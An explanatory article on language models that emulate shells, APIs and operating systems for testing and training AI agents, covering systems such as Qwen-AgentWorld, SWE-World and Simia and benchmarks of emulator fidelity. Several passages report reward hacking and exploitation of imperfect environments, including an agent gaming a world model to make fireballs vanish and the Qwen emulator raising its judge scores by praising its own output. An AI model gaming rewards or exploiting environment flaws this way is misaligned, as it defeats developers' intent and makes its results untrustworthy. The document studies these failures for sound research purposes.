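# Language models that emulate tools and operating systems for testing and training AI agents

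## Real, coded and emulated computers

A tool emulator is a language model that writes the replies a real computer program would have given. It usually writes them for a second language model working as an agent, which pursues a task by issuing actions, such as typed commands, and reading the replies. Ordinarily the replies come from a shell (the program that runs typed commands) or an API (the interface through which one program makes requests of another). An emulator instead writes text that looks like the output, without running anything, and the agent carries on as though it were using a real computer. Developers use emulators to test agents, and researchers also use them for training. Papers sometimes call them simulators or language world models.

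### The agent loop

An agent and its environment take turns. The agent issues an action, then the environment changes its state and returns an observation. The state is everything about the environment that affects later replies, such as files, database rows and running processes. The observation is the reply the agent sees, and it usually shows very little of the state. For example, a command that lists one folder shows nothing about the rest of the disk. A transition is the step from one state to the next, given an action.

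Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, formalize this as a partially observable Markov decision process. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a separate observation function gives the probability of each reply. The process is "partially observable" because the agent never sees s itself, so it has to choose its next action from the history of its past actions and the replies.

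Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number measuring how well an attempt went, and uses it to change the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions. Language-model agents often receive only one reward per attempt. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assigns the reward to the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the attempt and zero to every earlier token. If an agent issues forty commands, the reward reflects only whether the whole sequence worked.

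One common way to turn such a number into a better policy is Group Relative Policy Optimization. The agent tries the same task several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the agent makes four attempts, and the one that succeeds gets a reward of 1 while the other three get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success scores +1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the group.

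This method is crude because it credits every command in the winning attempt, including pointless ones and any that worked only because of a quirk in the environment. What the agent learns therefore depends heavily on the environment, which doesn't have to be a computer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model can be part of the agent, the environment, or both.

### One deletion, three environments

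Take a single command, `rm -r old_reports`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Afterwards the agent types `ls` to see what remains.

Suppose first that the agent works in a container, an isolated workspace on a real machine with its own files and installed software (Docker is the usual program for making them). When the agent runs `rm`, the operating system removes the folder from the container's file system. `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the observation is empty. The state is stored on the disk and in memory, so if the agent then runs `ls`, the command reads the disk and doesn't list the folder. The deletion can also have effects that nobody anticipated. For example, if another program in the container was reading a file from that folder every minute, it starts to fail.

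A small program can replace the container. It stores the environment's state in a table with one row per file, listing the file's path and contents. When the delete command arrives, a function removes every row whose path begins with `old_reports/`. `ls` queries the table, so the folder no longer appears. The other program that read from the folder exists here only if a programmer wrote it in. Several recent projects automatically generate environments of this type as executable code with local databases, according to *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026). The container and the table program are both executable environments, meaning that running code produces their replies.

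An emulator receives the same command as text and should output nothing, because a terminal would print nothing. The folder exists only in the transcript, which now includes the delete command. When `ls` arrives, the emulator has to write a listing that leaves the folder out, and it will do so if the earlier command still influences its output. The simulated computer's state is whatever text is in the emulator's context. The prompt in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes the emulator as a "precise terminal state simulator" and includes a snapshot of a container as the starting state.

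An emulator that keeps its state as text can lose part of it. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services for building agents, has an emulator that keeps the state as a written description of the starting conditions plus a log of earlier calls. According to the toolkit's *Tool Simulation* documentation, the log holds the latest 20 calls by default and drops the oldest when it is full. So if an agent deletes a folder and then makes 20 more calls, the log no longer includes the deletion, but every prompt still includes the starting description, in which the folder exists. A developer can raise the limit, but on a real disk the folder would stay deleted however many calls followed.

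In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) use a language model to emulate running programs but use real code to list, read and edit files, because they worry that a language model may invent files and badly mislead the agent.

### What makes an environment closed

Chess is a convenient setting for reinforcement learning. Moving a bishop has no effect outside the board, a property called containment here. Chess also has fixed rules, which anyone can look up, that determine in advance what each move does. An environment with both properties is closed. Backgammon is closed too, even though the dice are unpredictable, because the odds of each roll are known and playing doesn't change them.

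A command typed on a computer connected to the internet can email a stranger or wipe a customer's records. Its effects may also depend on remote servers whose owners change them without notice. Li and colleagues contrast traditional reinforcement-learning simulators, which have predefined states and actions and fixed transitions, with the more open-ended environments in which language-model agents now work.

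Most environments for agents fall somewhere between the two. A container with no network access is contained unless its isolation has a flaw. Code determines what each command does, though there is far more of that code than any one person will read. The table of files is closest to the board game.

Containment looks easy with an emulator, because an emulated deletion deletes nothing real, but fixed rules look much harder to achieve. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), which trains small agents on emulated tools, treats as a central concern that the same call in the same state may return different observations on different attempts. Randomness alone would be tolerable if someone could look up the odds, as in backgammon, but an emulator has no written rules, only the weights of a neural network. Whether such an environment counts as closed is the main open question about emulators, and much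 of the answer depends on what agents do with the gaps in the rules.

### Two ways to a false success

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Suppose the designer wants an agent to delete the folder `old_reports` to free up disk space, and a script gives the reward if no folder of that name exists at the end. An agent that renames the folder gets the full reward without freeing any space. The fault is in the scoring, since the computer renamed the folder correctly.

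Model exploitation is behaviour that does better in an imperfect model of the environment and worse in the real one, because the model gets some transitions wrong. For example, in *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs for as long as possible, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped fireballs in the imitation but would not in the real game. In some runs it kept the monsters from firing at all, and when a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move in a way that made it vanish.

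The size of the gap depended on how much randomness Ha and Schmidhuber put into the imitation. With the least randomness, the trained agent survived an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the imitation and 193 in the real game, where random play lasts 210. This was partly because the monsters in the imitation never fired at this setting, whatever the agent did. More randomness made the imitation harder to exploit. At the best setting, the agent lasted 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game, so a policy trained in an imperfect model can still transfer well.

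An emulated shell could go wrong in the same way. It might report success for every deletion, even of folders the user has no permission to touch. An agent trained in it would have no reason to learn to check permissions, and its commands would fail on a real machine. A coded environment may contain the same mistake, but a programmer can find the faulty line and fix it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines both failures as a swap in the ranking of two policies, caused by a change in the reward (hacking) or in the transitions (exploitation).

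### Why anyone uses an emulator

Researchers use language models to emulate tools mostly because the alternatives are inconvenient. Real APIs cost money and break. They also require access keys and impose usage quotas and rate limits, and their owners change or retire them often enough that experiments become hard to repeat, a problem that *SynthTools* (2025) describes. Reinforcement learning makes all of this worse because the agent has to attempt each task many times.

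Programmers have long dealt with this by writing mocks, canned replies that stand in for a service during a test. Mocks work as long as the replies don't depend on each other. Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator* announcement gives the example of an agent that searches for a flight and then checks on a booking. The second reply should depend on what the first call did, but a canned reply is fixed before the test starts.

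A coded environment would handle the booking properly, but someone has to build it. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with more than 5,000 tools. Writing and maintaining working versions of them all would have been a large engineering project. The system replays a recorded output where it has one and otherwise uses a language model to make up the reply.

Software repair tasks tend to need a container each, with the right version of everything the project depends on, and Sun and colleagues note that many projects never build or run reliably in one. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that the container images for two common collections of such tasks, *SWE-smith* and *SWE-bench Verified*, take up 295 and 605 gigabytes, and that preparing one environment takes about 89 seconds on average. These figures only partly support the case for emulation, because *SWE-MiniSandbox*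 cuts storage to 13.5 and 89 gigabytes and preparation to about 24 seconds with a lighter way to run the real code.

Safety is the stronger reason to use an emulator. An agent tested on a real production database might wipe it. Even harmless tests can send real emails or book real flights, Strands Agents warns, and they expose private data to a system still under test. In an emulator, the agent can carry out a dangerous action without real damage, and the tester can read what it did. Safety researchers adopted this approach early. Zhang and colleagues cite ToolEmu, an emulated sandbox for finding risky behaviour in agents without building the actual tools.

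### From a chatbot trick to developer software

The idea spread within days of ChatGPT's release. On 5 December 2022, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) shared a post by Jonas Degrave, who had told the chatbot to behave like a Linux shell and then typed increasingly complicated commands. The replies were surprisingly realistic. Degrave eventually sent requests over an imaginary internet to an imaginary copy of ChatGPT and received answers.

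Other people tried it that week with less consistent results. In one session the chatbot "compiled" and "ran" a small C program correctly, even after the user swapped some letters in the source code. It then got the contents of four one-letter files wrong, probably because the files existed only as text in the conversation.

Researchers have since trained models specifically for emulation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses "Sim RL" for training an agent inside an emulator and "Real RL" for training the same agent against a live search engine or a running terminal. Meanwhile, emulators that are just an ordinary chat model with instructions have become routine developer software.

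LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, includes an "LLM tool emulator", which its *Prebuilt middleware* page lists alongside utilities for retrying failed calls and limiting their number. A developer adds one line, `LLMToolEmulator()`, and a language model then answers the agent's tool calls. It emulates every tool unless the developer names particular ones. One of the tools in the example is `send_email`. The agent writes its message and gets a plausible reply, but no email is sent. LangChain recommends the emulator for testing agents without executing real tools and for working with tools that are expensive, unavailable or not yet written. Any chat model can serve as the emulator. The default is Claude Sonnet 4.5, but LangChain now asks developers to choose a model themselves.

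The same page also describes a shell tool that actually runs commands, by default with full access to the host machine. LangChain advises using that default only in trusted environments where the agent already runs inside a container or virtual machine.

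## How a language model plays a shell or an API

An emulator handles one action at a time. Ordinary software assembles a prompt that includes the agent's latest command, runs the language model, extracts the simulated reply from the model's output and returns it to the agent. Everything in the reply must come from the prompt or from what the model learned in training.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* is a good example because it includes a terminal prompt with most of its parts filled in. Alibaba's Qwen team presented the system in June 2026. It is a language model that emulates seven kinds of environment: terminals, software-engineering tools, web search, MCP servers (programs that offer tools to language models through a shared protocol), Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. For phones, browsers and desktops, it uses text descriptions of the screen instead of images.

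### A terminal in five parts

| Part of the prompt | What it contains for a terminal | New for each session? |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | The job of predicting a Linux terminal's exact output, with rules on side effects, errors and formatting | No |
| Action space | The format of the agent's commands and the meaning of special keys | No |
| Initial state | Operating system, installed packages, memory, free disk space, working directory | Yes |
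| Demonstrations | Eight sample turns in which someone downloads and builds a software project | No |
| Simulation instruction | Anything unusual that should happen in this session | Yes |

In the example, the initial state describes an Ubuntu machine with Python 3.10.12, 16 GB of memory and 41 GB free on a 64 GB disk. The emulator can copy details like these from the prompt into many later replies, such as when the agent asks which version of Python is installed. Without them, it would have to guess.

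The demonstrations show that a terminal doesn't print everything at once, which a chat model could easily miss. In the first sample turn, the user types a command to download a code repository and sees only the first line of output. In the second, the user types nothing, waits three seconds and sees the rest of the progress report.

The simulation instruction has no counterpart on a real computer. In the example, it describes a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space, on which an agent will try to install PyTorch, a large machine-learning library. The download should reach 100%, and the installation should then fail during unpacking with the error "No space left on device". If the agent investigates, the installer's cache should still list the partly downloaded file, and the disk-usage command should show that the temporary folder is full.

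Someone had to think of these consequences because there is no real disk. On a real machine, a tester could fill the disk with junk, and the cache listing and usage report would automatically be right. The snapshot in the same prompt lists 41 GB free, so the emulator has to let the instruction override it. If the agent deletes some files to make room, nothing in the prompt determines how much space that frees, so the emulator has to improvise. Emulation is still attractive because a developer can produce a rare failure by writing one paragraph. The Qwen team added such instructions to some of the training sessions so that the emulator would learn to follow them.

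### From keystrokes to a reply

The agent sends its command to the emulator as JSON, a common text format for structured data. To list a folder's contents, it sends `{"keystrokes": "ls -la\n", "duration": 0.1}`, where `\n` stands for the Enter key and the duration is the time to wait before reading the screen. The software passes this to the language model as a user message, and the model writes the terminal's output as its reply.

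Qwen's model card for the smaller version of the emulator shows an even simpler call, with two messages. One tells the model to act as a Linux terminal, and the other contains the command `ls -la /home/user/project/`. The call includes no snapshot, so the model has to make up the project's files. Qwen has also published the model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the emulator.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* writes the prediction as

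ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o≤ₜ, a≤ₜ)

Here c is the five-part prompt, o≤ₜ is every observation so far, a≤ₜ is every action up to and including the current one, and f is the language model. The hat on ôₜ₊₁ marks a prediction of the next observation. During training, the team compares this prediction with what a real environment returned.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) sets a formula of this kind beside one for a real environment:

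(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The emulator's formula does not include the state s, so a change of state persists only if it can be inferred from the transcript. This is easy when a command deletes a folder, but much harder when an installation script changes forty files and prints only "done".

Qwen-AgentWorld writes out its reasoning, which can be long, before it writes its prediction. In one session, the agent requests a page from a server on its own machine and pipes the result into a Python tool that formats JSON. The reasoning goes through six steps. Node.js isn't installed, so the server never started and nothing is listening on the port. The request therefore fails silently, because of an option the agent used. The Python tool receives empty input and raises a particular error, which the emulator then prints. A real computer would produce the same error message just by running the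 command.

The emulator sometimes reasons step by step through tasks that are trivial for a computer. To predict the size of a file it had seen earlier in a session, it counted the characters one at a time, including line breaks, and got the correct answer of 53 bytes. When a program generated random numbers from a fixed starting value, however, real Python would have produced the same numbers every time, and the emulator had no practical way to calculate them. It acknowledged this in its reasoning and settled for output in the right format. In 129 of these reasoning traces, the Qwen team found that the model interrupted itself with "Wait!" an average of 10.4 times per reply, with a maximum of 56.

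The agent should not see the model's reasoning, so the software has to separate it from the reply. The Qwen team uses tags to mark where the predicted observation begins and ends. In Sun and colleagues' SWE-World, which emulates running programs, the model finishes with a JSON object of three fields: the program's normal output, its error messages and its exit code (which is zero if the program succeeded). Ordinary code can then read each field without interpreting the prose around it.

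The reply joins the history before the next turn begins, along with any mistakes in it. If the emulator lists a file that shouldn't exist, it will keep listing that file as long as its later replies are consistent with the history.

A setting called the temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. The example in Qwen's model card uses 0.6. Sun and colleagues use 0, which makes the model pick the most likely token every time, so the same prompt should produce the same reply.

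### A customer record with no database

An API reply has a fixed format, which seems easier to imitate than the output of a shell command, but the model must still make up the content. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, a system in which a general-purpose reasoning model emulates tools, including those of an airline's customer-service desk. In the paper's reinforcement-learning runs, the model is OpenAI's o4-mini. Its prompt contains the tool specifications, the expected reply formats, the conversation so far and one reference conversation from a comparable task, but the model has no customer database.

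In one example, the agent calls `get_user_details` for a customer with the ID `nina_cho_7712`. The emulator first reasons that the reference conversation contains no such call, so it must construct a record itself. It takes what it can from the reservation details it already has and fills the remaining fields with plausible data. The agent receives a complete record with an email address at example.com, a home address at 123 Main St in New York, a birth date in March 1990, a credit card, regular membership and one reservation, T702LM.

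Simia's prompt for these customer-service tasks instructs the emulator to first check that the agent wrapped such a call in the right tags and wrote valid JSON, and to return an error message if it didn't. If the call is well formed, the emulator should look for a matching result in the reference conversation and reuse it. If there is none, it should generate a reasonable result. The prompt also has the same model write the customer's messages and end the conversation when the task is complete.

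Most of the invented fields, such as the address, are harmless because they don't affect whether the customer should get a refund. But suppose the airline refunds cancelled flights only for gold members. Whether the agent should grant a refund would then depend on the value "regular", which the emulator generated only when the agent looked up the customer. At a real airline, the customer's status exists before anyone looks it up.

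The emulator for Simia's office tasks gets more information. Its prompt includes the task's test data and a list of permitted actions for each application, and any action not on the list should fail. This limits what the emulator can invent, but someone has to prepare the data.

### State in the history

Simia's airline desk and Qwen-AgentWorld both use the conversation history as their record of what has happened. Once the emulator has invented a birth date for Nina Cho, the date is in the transcript, and the emulator can copy it if the agent asks again.

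Emulation by a language model can work surprisingly well. In one session, Qwen-AgentWorld emulated a workspace in Notion, a note-taking application, across nine consecutive API calls. It listed the same user ID as the creator of every item and linked every block of text to the correct parent page. In another session, two identical files received the same checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents), as on a real machine.

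The obvious limit is length. In the data for the last stage of Qwen-AgentWorld's training, sessions with MCP servers average about 63,000 tokens and 29 turns, and the team discarded every session whose history exceeded 128,000 tokens. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) raises a more basic problem. The true state may be too large to fit in a prompt, so whoever prepares the prompt has to choose what to include before knowing what the agent will do. The prompt then probably omits something the next reply depends on and includes plenty that is irrelevant to it. For example, if an agent has opened ten of the 3,000 files in a software project and then searches the whole project for a function name, the correct reply depends on 2,990 files that appear nowhere in the history.

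History also doesn't carry over between training attempts at the same task, because each attempt starts with an empty transcript. For example, Nina Cho could be a regular member in one attempt and a gold member in another.

### A list of past replies

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* addresses inconsistent tool responses across attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent makes the same call in two attempts. In one, the emulated tool reports that a part is in stock, and the agent succeeds. In the other, the tool reports that the part is sold out, and the agent fails. Training then makes the call more likely because of the first attempt and less likely because of the second. Across thousands of attempts, this noise can hide the effects of the agent's own choices.

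To answer equivalent calls consistently, the system keeps a list of past calls and the emulator's replies for each task. Each entry records the tool's name, its arguments, and the reply. When a new call arrives, the emulator looks for an entry with the same meaning, even if the wording differs, and repeats the stored reply. If it finds none, it writes a new reply, which the system adds to the list. A single call to the model handles both the matching and the writing.

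The list stays small because each task has its own tools, about four on average. With 16 attempts per task and 10 calls per attempt, it could reach at most 160 entries, but it averaged 30.1 after training, which suggests that the attempts repeat each other a lot. A list that short fits in the emulator's prompt, so the system doesn't need a search engine to find the relevant entries.

The tools in this system are fictional, and so are their replies. In one task, the agent has to write a family newsletter for an elderly person. A language model playing the user mentions a voice message about planting flowers with a grandchild and links to an audio file that doesn't exist. The agent passes the link to a tool called VoiceTranscriber, and the emulator returns a transcript about planting marigolds along the garden path, with a confidence score of 0.96. When the agent requests a quotation about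 gardens and memory from another tool, the emulator returns a real line by Wordsworth, correctly attributed. The agent can't tell from the format of the two replies that the quotation is real and the recording isn't.

One weakness of the list is that each entry records the call and the reply but not the state in which the agent made the call. If an agent looks up a booking, cancels it and looks it up again, the two lookups are identical, and the list contains the reply from before the cancellation. A careful emulator could notice the cancellation in the conversation and write a different reply, but strict matching would return the old one. The list therefore suits questions whose answers don't change during a task, such as what is on a recording. For anything the agent can alter, the list may keep replies consistent with each other but make them inconsistent with the agent's changes.

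### Real files, emulated programs

SWE-World, which trains agents to repair software, avoids the problem for files by using real ones in a sandbox. The sandbox has a file system and a terminal but lacks the software that a particular project needs to run.

The system sorts each command by whether it runs the project's code. Suppose an agent is investigating a bug. It searches for a function with `grep`, reads a file with `cat` and changes a line with an editing tool. The sandbox executes all three. The agent then runs `python reproduce_issue.py` to check whether the bug is gone and runs the project's tests with `pytest`. The system sends these two commands to the transition model, a language model that predicts what they would have printed. When the agent submits its repair, another language model predicts the result of the final tests and assigns the reward.

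Sun and colleagues cite both cost and the risk of invented files as reasons for this division. A computer can list a folder almost instantly without understanding the code, so using a large language model would be slow and expensive. The emulator replaces only the running of the project's code, the step that needs an expensive container.

The transition model's prompt is quite different from Qwen-AgentWorld's. It consists of an analysis of the bug by another language model, the original bug report, the command, the code that the command would run, the agent's changes so far and the correct repair, which the agent never sees. It doesn't include the conversation history. The emulator doesn't need the history to account for earlier edits, because they are saved in the files and the software copies them into the prompt. Its output can therefore stay consistent with the code over a long session.

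But programs can change files too, and this division doesn't account for that. The transition model returns only text and an exit code, neither of which alters the sandbox. If an emulated script prints that it has saved `results.csv`, a later `ls` runs on the real file system and doesn't list the file. The agent may then waste several turns looking for a bug in correct code. This is probably tolerable for repair work, where an agent mostly needs error messages and test results from a program, but it would be a serious problem for an agent that processes data.

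### Prompted and trained emulators

The quickest way to get an emulator is to write a prompt for a general model, as Simia and *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* do. Writing a good prompt can take a lot of work, which the Qwen team automated. A language model drafted a prompt, the emulator used it to predict real replies it hadn't seen, a judge scored the predictions, and the first model revised the prompt based on the mistakes. The team ran this loop for ten rounds in each of twelve parallel runs. Human reviewers approved the twelve resulting prompts, which range from about 30 to about 1,100 lines.

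Training an emulator seems to help more when its replies have a right answer. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, agents learned no more from an emulator with 235 billion parameters than from one with 30 billion. That makes sense for invented tools, because there is no real VoiceTranscriber to compare with and any sensible, well-formatted reply will do. A Python script, however, has a correct output. SWE-World compared two trained emulators with two general models that were only given a prompt. The larger trained emulator narrowly beat the better general model, while the smaller one did worse than both general models.

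Of the two trained systems, SWE-World has the simpler training method. SWE-World let agents work on software tasks in real containers and recorded what each program printed. This produced 26,000 examples, each pairing a prompt with the true output. Failed repairs were as useful as successful ones, since a crashed program's output still shows what a crash looks like. SWE-World then trained general models with 32 and 72 billion parameters to produce the recorded outputs.

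Sun and colleagues also tried training the emulator to reason before replying. The recordings contain no reasoning, so they gave another model both the prompt and the true output and had it write an argument leading to that output as if it didn't know the answer. A judge removed arguments that gave the answer away. In a test with the 32-billion-parameter emulator, the reasoning raised the agent's success rate by less than one percentage point and made replies slower. They conclude that reasoning usually isn't worthwhile for single commands, because an agent can cope with small errors in a program's output and correct itself later.

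Qwen-AgentWorld used much more reasoning and much more training overall. It started with more than 10 million recorded sessions from three sources: agents run on the project's own containers, tool servers and virtual machines; public material such as terminal recordings and logs of tool calls; and sessions from the development of earlier Qwen models. It removed the agent's private reasoning from each session and kept only the actions and the replies. A session with twelve turns then provides twelve prediction problems, each pairing the session up to and including an action with the real reply to that action.

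Training on these sessions has three stages. The first, continual pre-training, is next-token prediction without any reasoning. The team added texts on subjects such as medicine, law, finance and industrial control, because a model emulating a hospital system needs some medical knowledge to produce believable records.

Many replies in the recordings teach the model almost nothing, so the team sorted them by how many words they share with the action. Suppose the agent sends "think: check the disk space first" to a note-taking tool, which returns "thought: check the disk space first". The reply repeats five of the six words in the action, so the overlap is 83%. Only one of the reply's six words is new, so the novelty is 17%. The team labels a reply an echo if the overlap is at least 70% and the novelty is below 30%, and the model learns from only 5% of the tokens in echoes. It learns from all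 the tokens in replies of mostly new information, such as the contents of a file. The echoes stay in the transcript because later replies may refer to them.

In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the emulator learns to reason before it answers. A general-purpose reasoning model made three attempts at each of 10,250 prediction problems, and a judge picked the best. The team discarded problems whose best attempt was poor, which left 7,094 examples.

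The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the emulator acts as the agent and is rewarded for how well it predicts each reply. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. For some problems, a small program also checks whether the reply is right, and the two signals are weighted nine to one. The team uses the program partly to limit reward hacking, since the emulator had learned to raise its scores by praising its own output. The pool for this stage has about 92,000 problems, more than a third of them from terminals. Each comes from a different session, because training collapsed quickly when many problems shared the same opening.

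Both trained emulators depend on the environments they are meant to replace. SWE-World trains agents without containers, but its developers needed containers to record what real programs print. To make that work worthwhile, they use the emulator on projects for which they never built a container, and they collected 16,600 repair tasks from 3,763 code repositories for this purpose. If one of those projects doesn't run anywhere, nobody can compare the emulator's output with the project's real output.

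## How faithfully emulators reproduce real behaviour

Researchers check an emulator by running the same action in the real environment and comparing the results. Several groups did this in 2026, and their findings depend heavily on what they compared. Emulated replies are often close to the real ones, but the emulated state of the environment is usually wrong when a single action changes two or more things.

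### Grading the replies

The Qwen team graded emulators' replies with AgentWorldBench, a benchmark described in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. Five strong agents attempted tasks from nine existing benchmarks in real environments, and the team recorded every action and reply. The emulator being tested receives the true history of a session up to some action and predicts the next reply. GPT-5.2 then compares the prediction with the recorded reply and scores it on the five criteria used in Qwen-AgentWorld's training, which include format and factuality. The final score is the average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The benchmark has 2,170 predictions and covers all seven kinds of environment that Qwen-AgentWorld emulates.

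The judge's instructions allow plausible values for details that no emulator could know, such as a process ID, the number that an operating system assigns to a running program. If the real ID is 18204, an emulated ID of 42731 is acceptable. But if the agent wrote a file earlier in the session, the emulated contents of that file must match exactly.

The larger Qwen-AgentWorld came first in June 2026 with an average of 58.71, just ahead of GPT-5.4 (58.25) and Claude Opus 4.6 (57.80). The scores rate how closely the emulated replies resemble real ones, so 58.71 doesn't mean that 59% of the replies were right. The lead over GPT-5.4 means little because the Qwen team trained its emulator to score well on these criteria. The differences between environments are more informative. The best score was 70.10 for tool servers and 68.49 for software-engineering tools, but only 37.82 for web search. An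 emulator can often work out from the history what an edited file contains, but the text of a search result depends on web pages that aren't in the prompt.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, from October 2026, has newer scores for four of the seven environments:

| | Terminal | Software engineering | Android | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in June 2026 | 59.18 | 68.49 | 61.74 | 54.66 |
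| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard prompt | 55.76 | 65.87 | 62.80 | 54.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with stored state and notes from recorded sessions | 65.42 | 70.59 | 65.10 | 59.55 |

With the standard prompt, the newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better overall than the best models had in June, but it improved when it could look things up. Its web pages with the standard prompt scored 92.8 for format and only 37.6 for factuality, so an emulated page tends to have the right structure but the wrong content.

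### Right replies, wrong states

A reply usually shows only a little of the state, so a judge who reads only replies can miss most of what went wrong. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) graded the reply and the state separately. They had an agent use the tools in coded environments, such as a fund-management system and a login service that checks one-time passwords, while software recorded the state before and after every call. From these records they selected 400 calls in 167 environments.

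For each call, the emulator's prompt contains the complete earlier state, the call and the tool's source code. The emulator has to write the reply and list every field that changes. Software then applies those changes to the earlier state and compares the result with the state the real code produced. Both the reply and the state have to match exactly.

This test is easier in one respect than what Simia's airline desk or Qwen-AgentWorld has to do, because the emulator gets the full state and only has to work through code in the prompt.

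Seven leading models, tested without extended reasoning, got the state right at least 97% of the time in every category of calls that leave the state unchanged, including calls that fail. On calls that change the state, they scored from 10% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 23% (Qwen3.5-397B). The table gives the range across the seven models and the results from a larger set of 1,300 calls that Liu and colleagues added later.

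| Fields that change | State right, 400 calls | State right, 1,300 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% | 1–9% |

The replies were much more accurate than the states. On calls with five changes, GLM-5 wrote exactly the right reply 90% of the time but got the state right 2% of the time.

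In one of these calls, an agent returns a piece of equipment. The real code updates four fields and adds an entry to a log. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the correct reply but left out one of the field updates and the log entry. The agent could not detect these omissions from the reply. If the agent later opens the log, the entry may be missing, and the agent cannot tell whether it or the emulator made the mistake.

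Errors like this are common. Liu and colleagues report that when DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a wrong state on calls with three or more changes, the reply was still correct in 50 to 64% of cases. Their breakdown by number of changes gives higher shares, between 63 and 90% on calls with three to five changes. This is probably the most important result in the paper, because an agent can react to a strange error message but not to a mistake it never sees, and a developer reading the transcript won't see it either.

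Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 rarely matched the real tool's reply on calls that change state. They often wrote only the message, such as "User reputation updated successfully", where the real tool puts it inside a small JSON structure. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models may be safer emulators because their errors are easier to notice. This seems doubtful, because the format was often wrong even when the state was right, so a badly formatted reply is weak evidence about the state. Outside a benchmark, there is also no true reply to compare it with.

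### Where the wrong states come from

Many of the errors are omissions. When a call that makes three or more changes should have created something new, such as a log entry, the models left it out in 68 to 79% of the states they got wrong. They were better at updating fields that already existed. The main effect of a call is usually obvious from its name, but a log entry may come from a line near the end of the code.

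Other values are impossible to predict. GPT-5.4 got all four fields right for the returned equipment and added the log entry, but it still failed because the real program generated the entry's identifier while running and GPT-5.4 had to make one up. In the login service, entering a one-time password changes five fields, one of which stores the current time. Qwen3.5 was the only model to identify all five, but the time it predicted was 34 seconds off.

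The strangest errors came from rules that the models invented. In one call, an agent marks task T-002 as completed. The prompt shows that the task is "in progress" and has no completion time, and the real code only changes the status and stores the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead returned an error, "Task 'T-002' is already completed", and changed nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.7 rejected the same call because of problems that did not exist, an unfinished dependency and a missing task respectively.

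Liu and colleagues think the models relied on what task-management software usually does instead of the code they were given. Such software often refuses to complete a task twice. The same thing seems to have happened when an agent submitted three wildlife sightings. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates from the same minute, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected the latitudes as invalid, including 38.75, roughly the latitude of Lisbon.

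The agent can at least see an invented rule, but it may then respond sensibly to a problem that doesn't exist. After Gemini's reply, for example, it might spend several turns looking for the unfinished dependency, and the emulator could easily invent one for it to find.

### How far to trust the low scores

Exact matching makes the models look worse than they are. For the completed task, the real code stored a completion time of 1774080132.66 seconds. A model that marked the task as completed but stored a time one second later would have failed too, although the difference would not have mattered to any agent's work. AgentWorldBench would have accepted any plausible time.

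For the six models in Liu and colleagues' breakdown, 23 to 28% of the wrong states on calls with three or more changes involved a time or some other value that exists only when the program runs. If we counted all of these states as correct, even though many contained other mistakes, the models would have been right on about 30 to 42% of these calls, which is much better than their actual scores but still less than half.

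Some groups are also very small. Only 20 of the 400 calls fail in the real environment, and a few groups with more than six changes have only four to six calls each, so a single call can move their scores by 17 to 25 percentage points. The larger set has 100 calls for each number of changes and shows the same broad decline. At five changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 5% right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10%.

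The number of changes is only a rough guide to difficulty. Several models did better at seven changes than at five or six, so the drop is less sharp than the paper's term "state-change cliff" suggests. Liu and colleagues found that when models got large updates right, the changes were nearly always repetitive. Blocking ten consecutive days in a property's booking calendar changes ten fields, but only the date differs between them. Verifying a password changes only five fields, each for a different reason.

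Liu and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning switched on, and the models still got only 19 to 25% of the state-changing calls right. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10 to 19%, but most of the others hardly changed. Gemini's replies improved from 73 to 86% correct and its states only from 23 to 24%, so reasoning mostly made its errors harder to notice.

Training helped a little more. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on 6,230 examples from other environments, got 45.3% of all 400 states right, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven models without reasoning. At five changes, it got 2% right.

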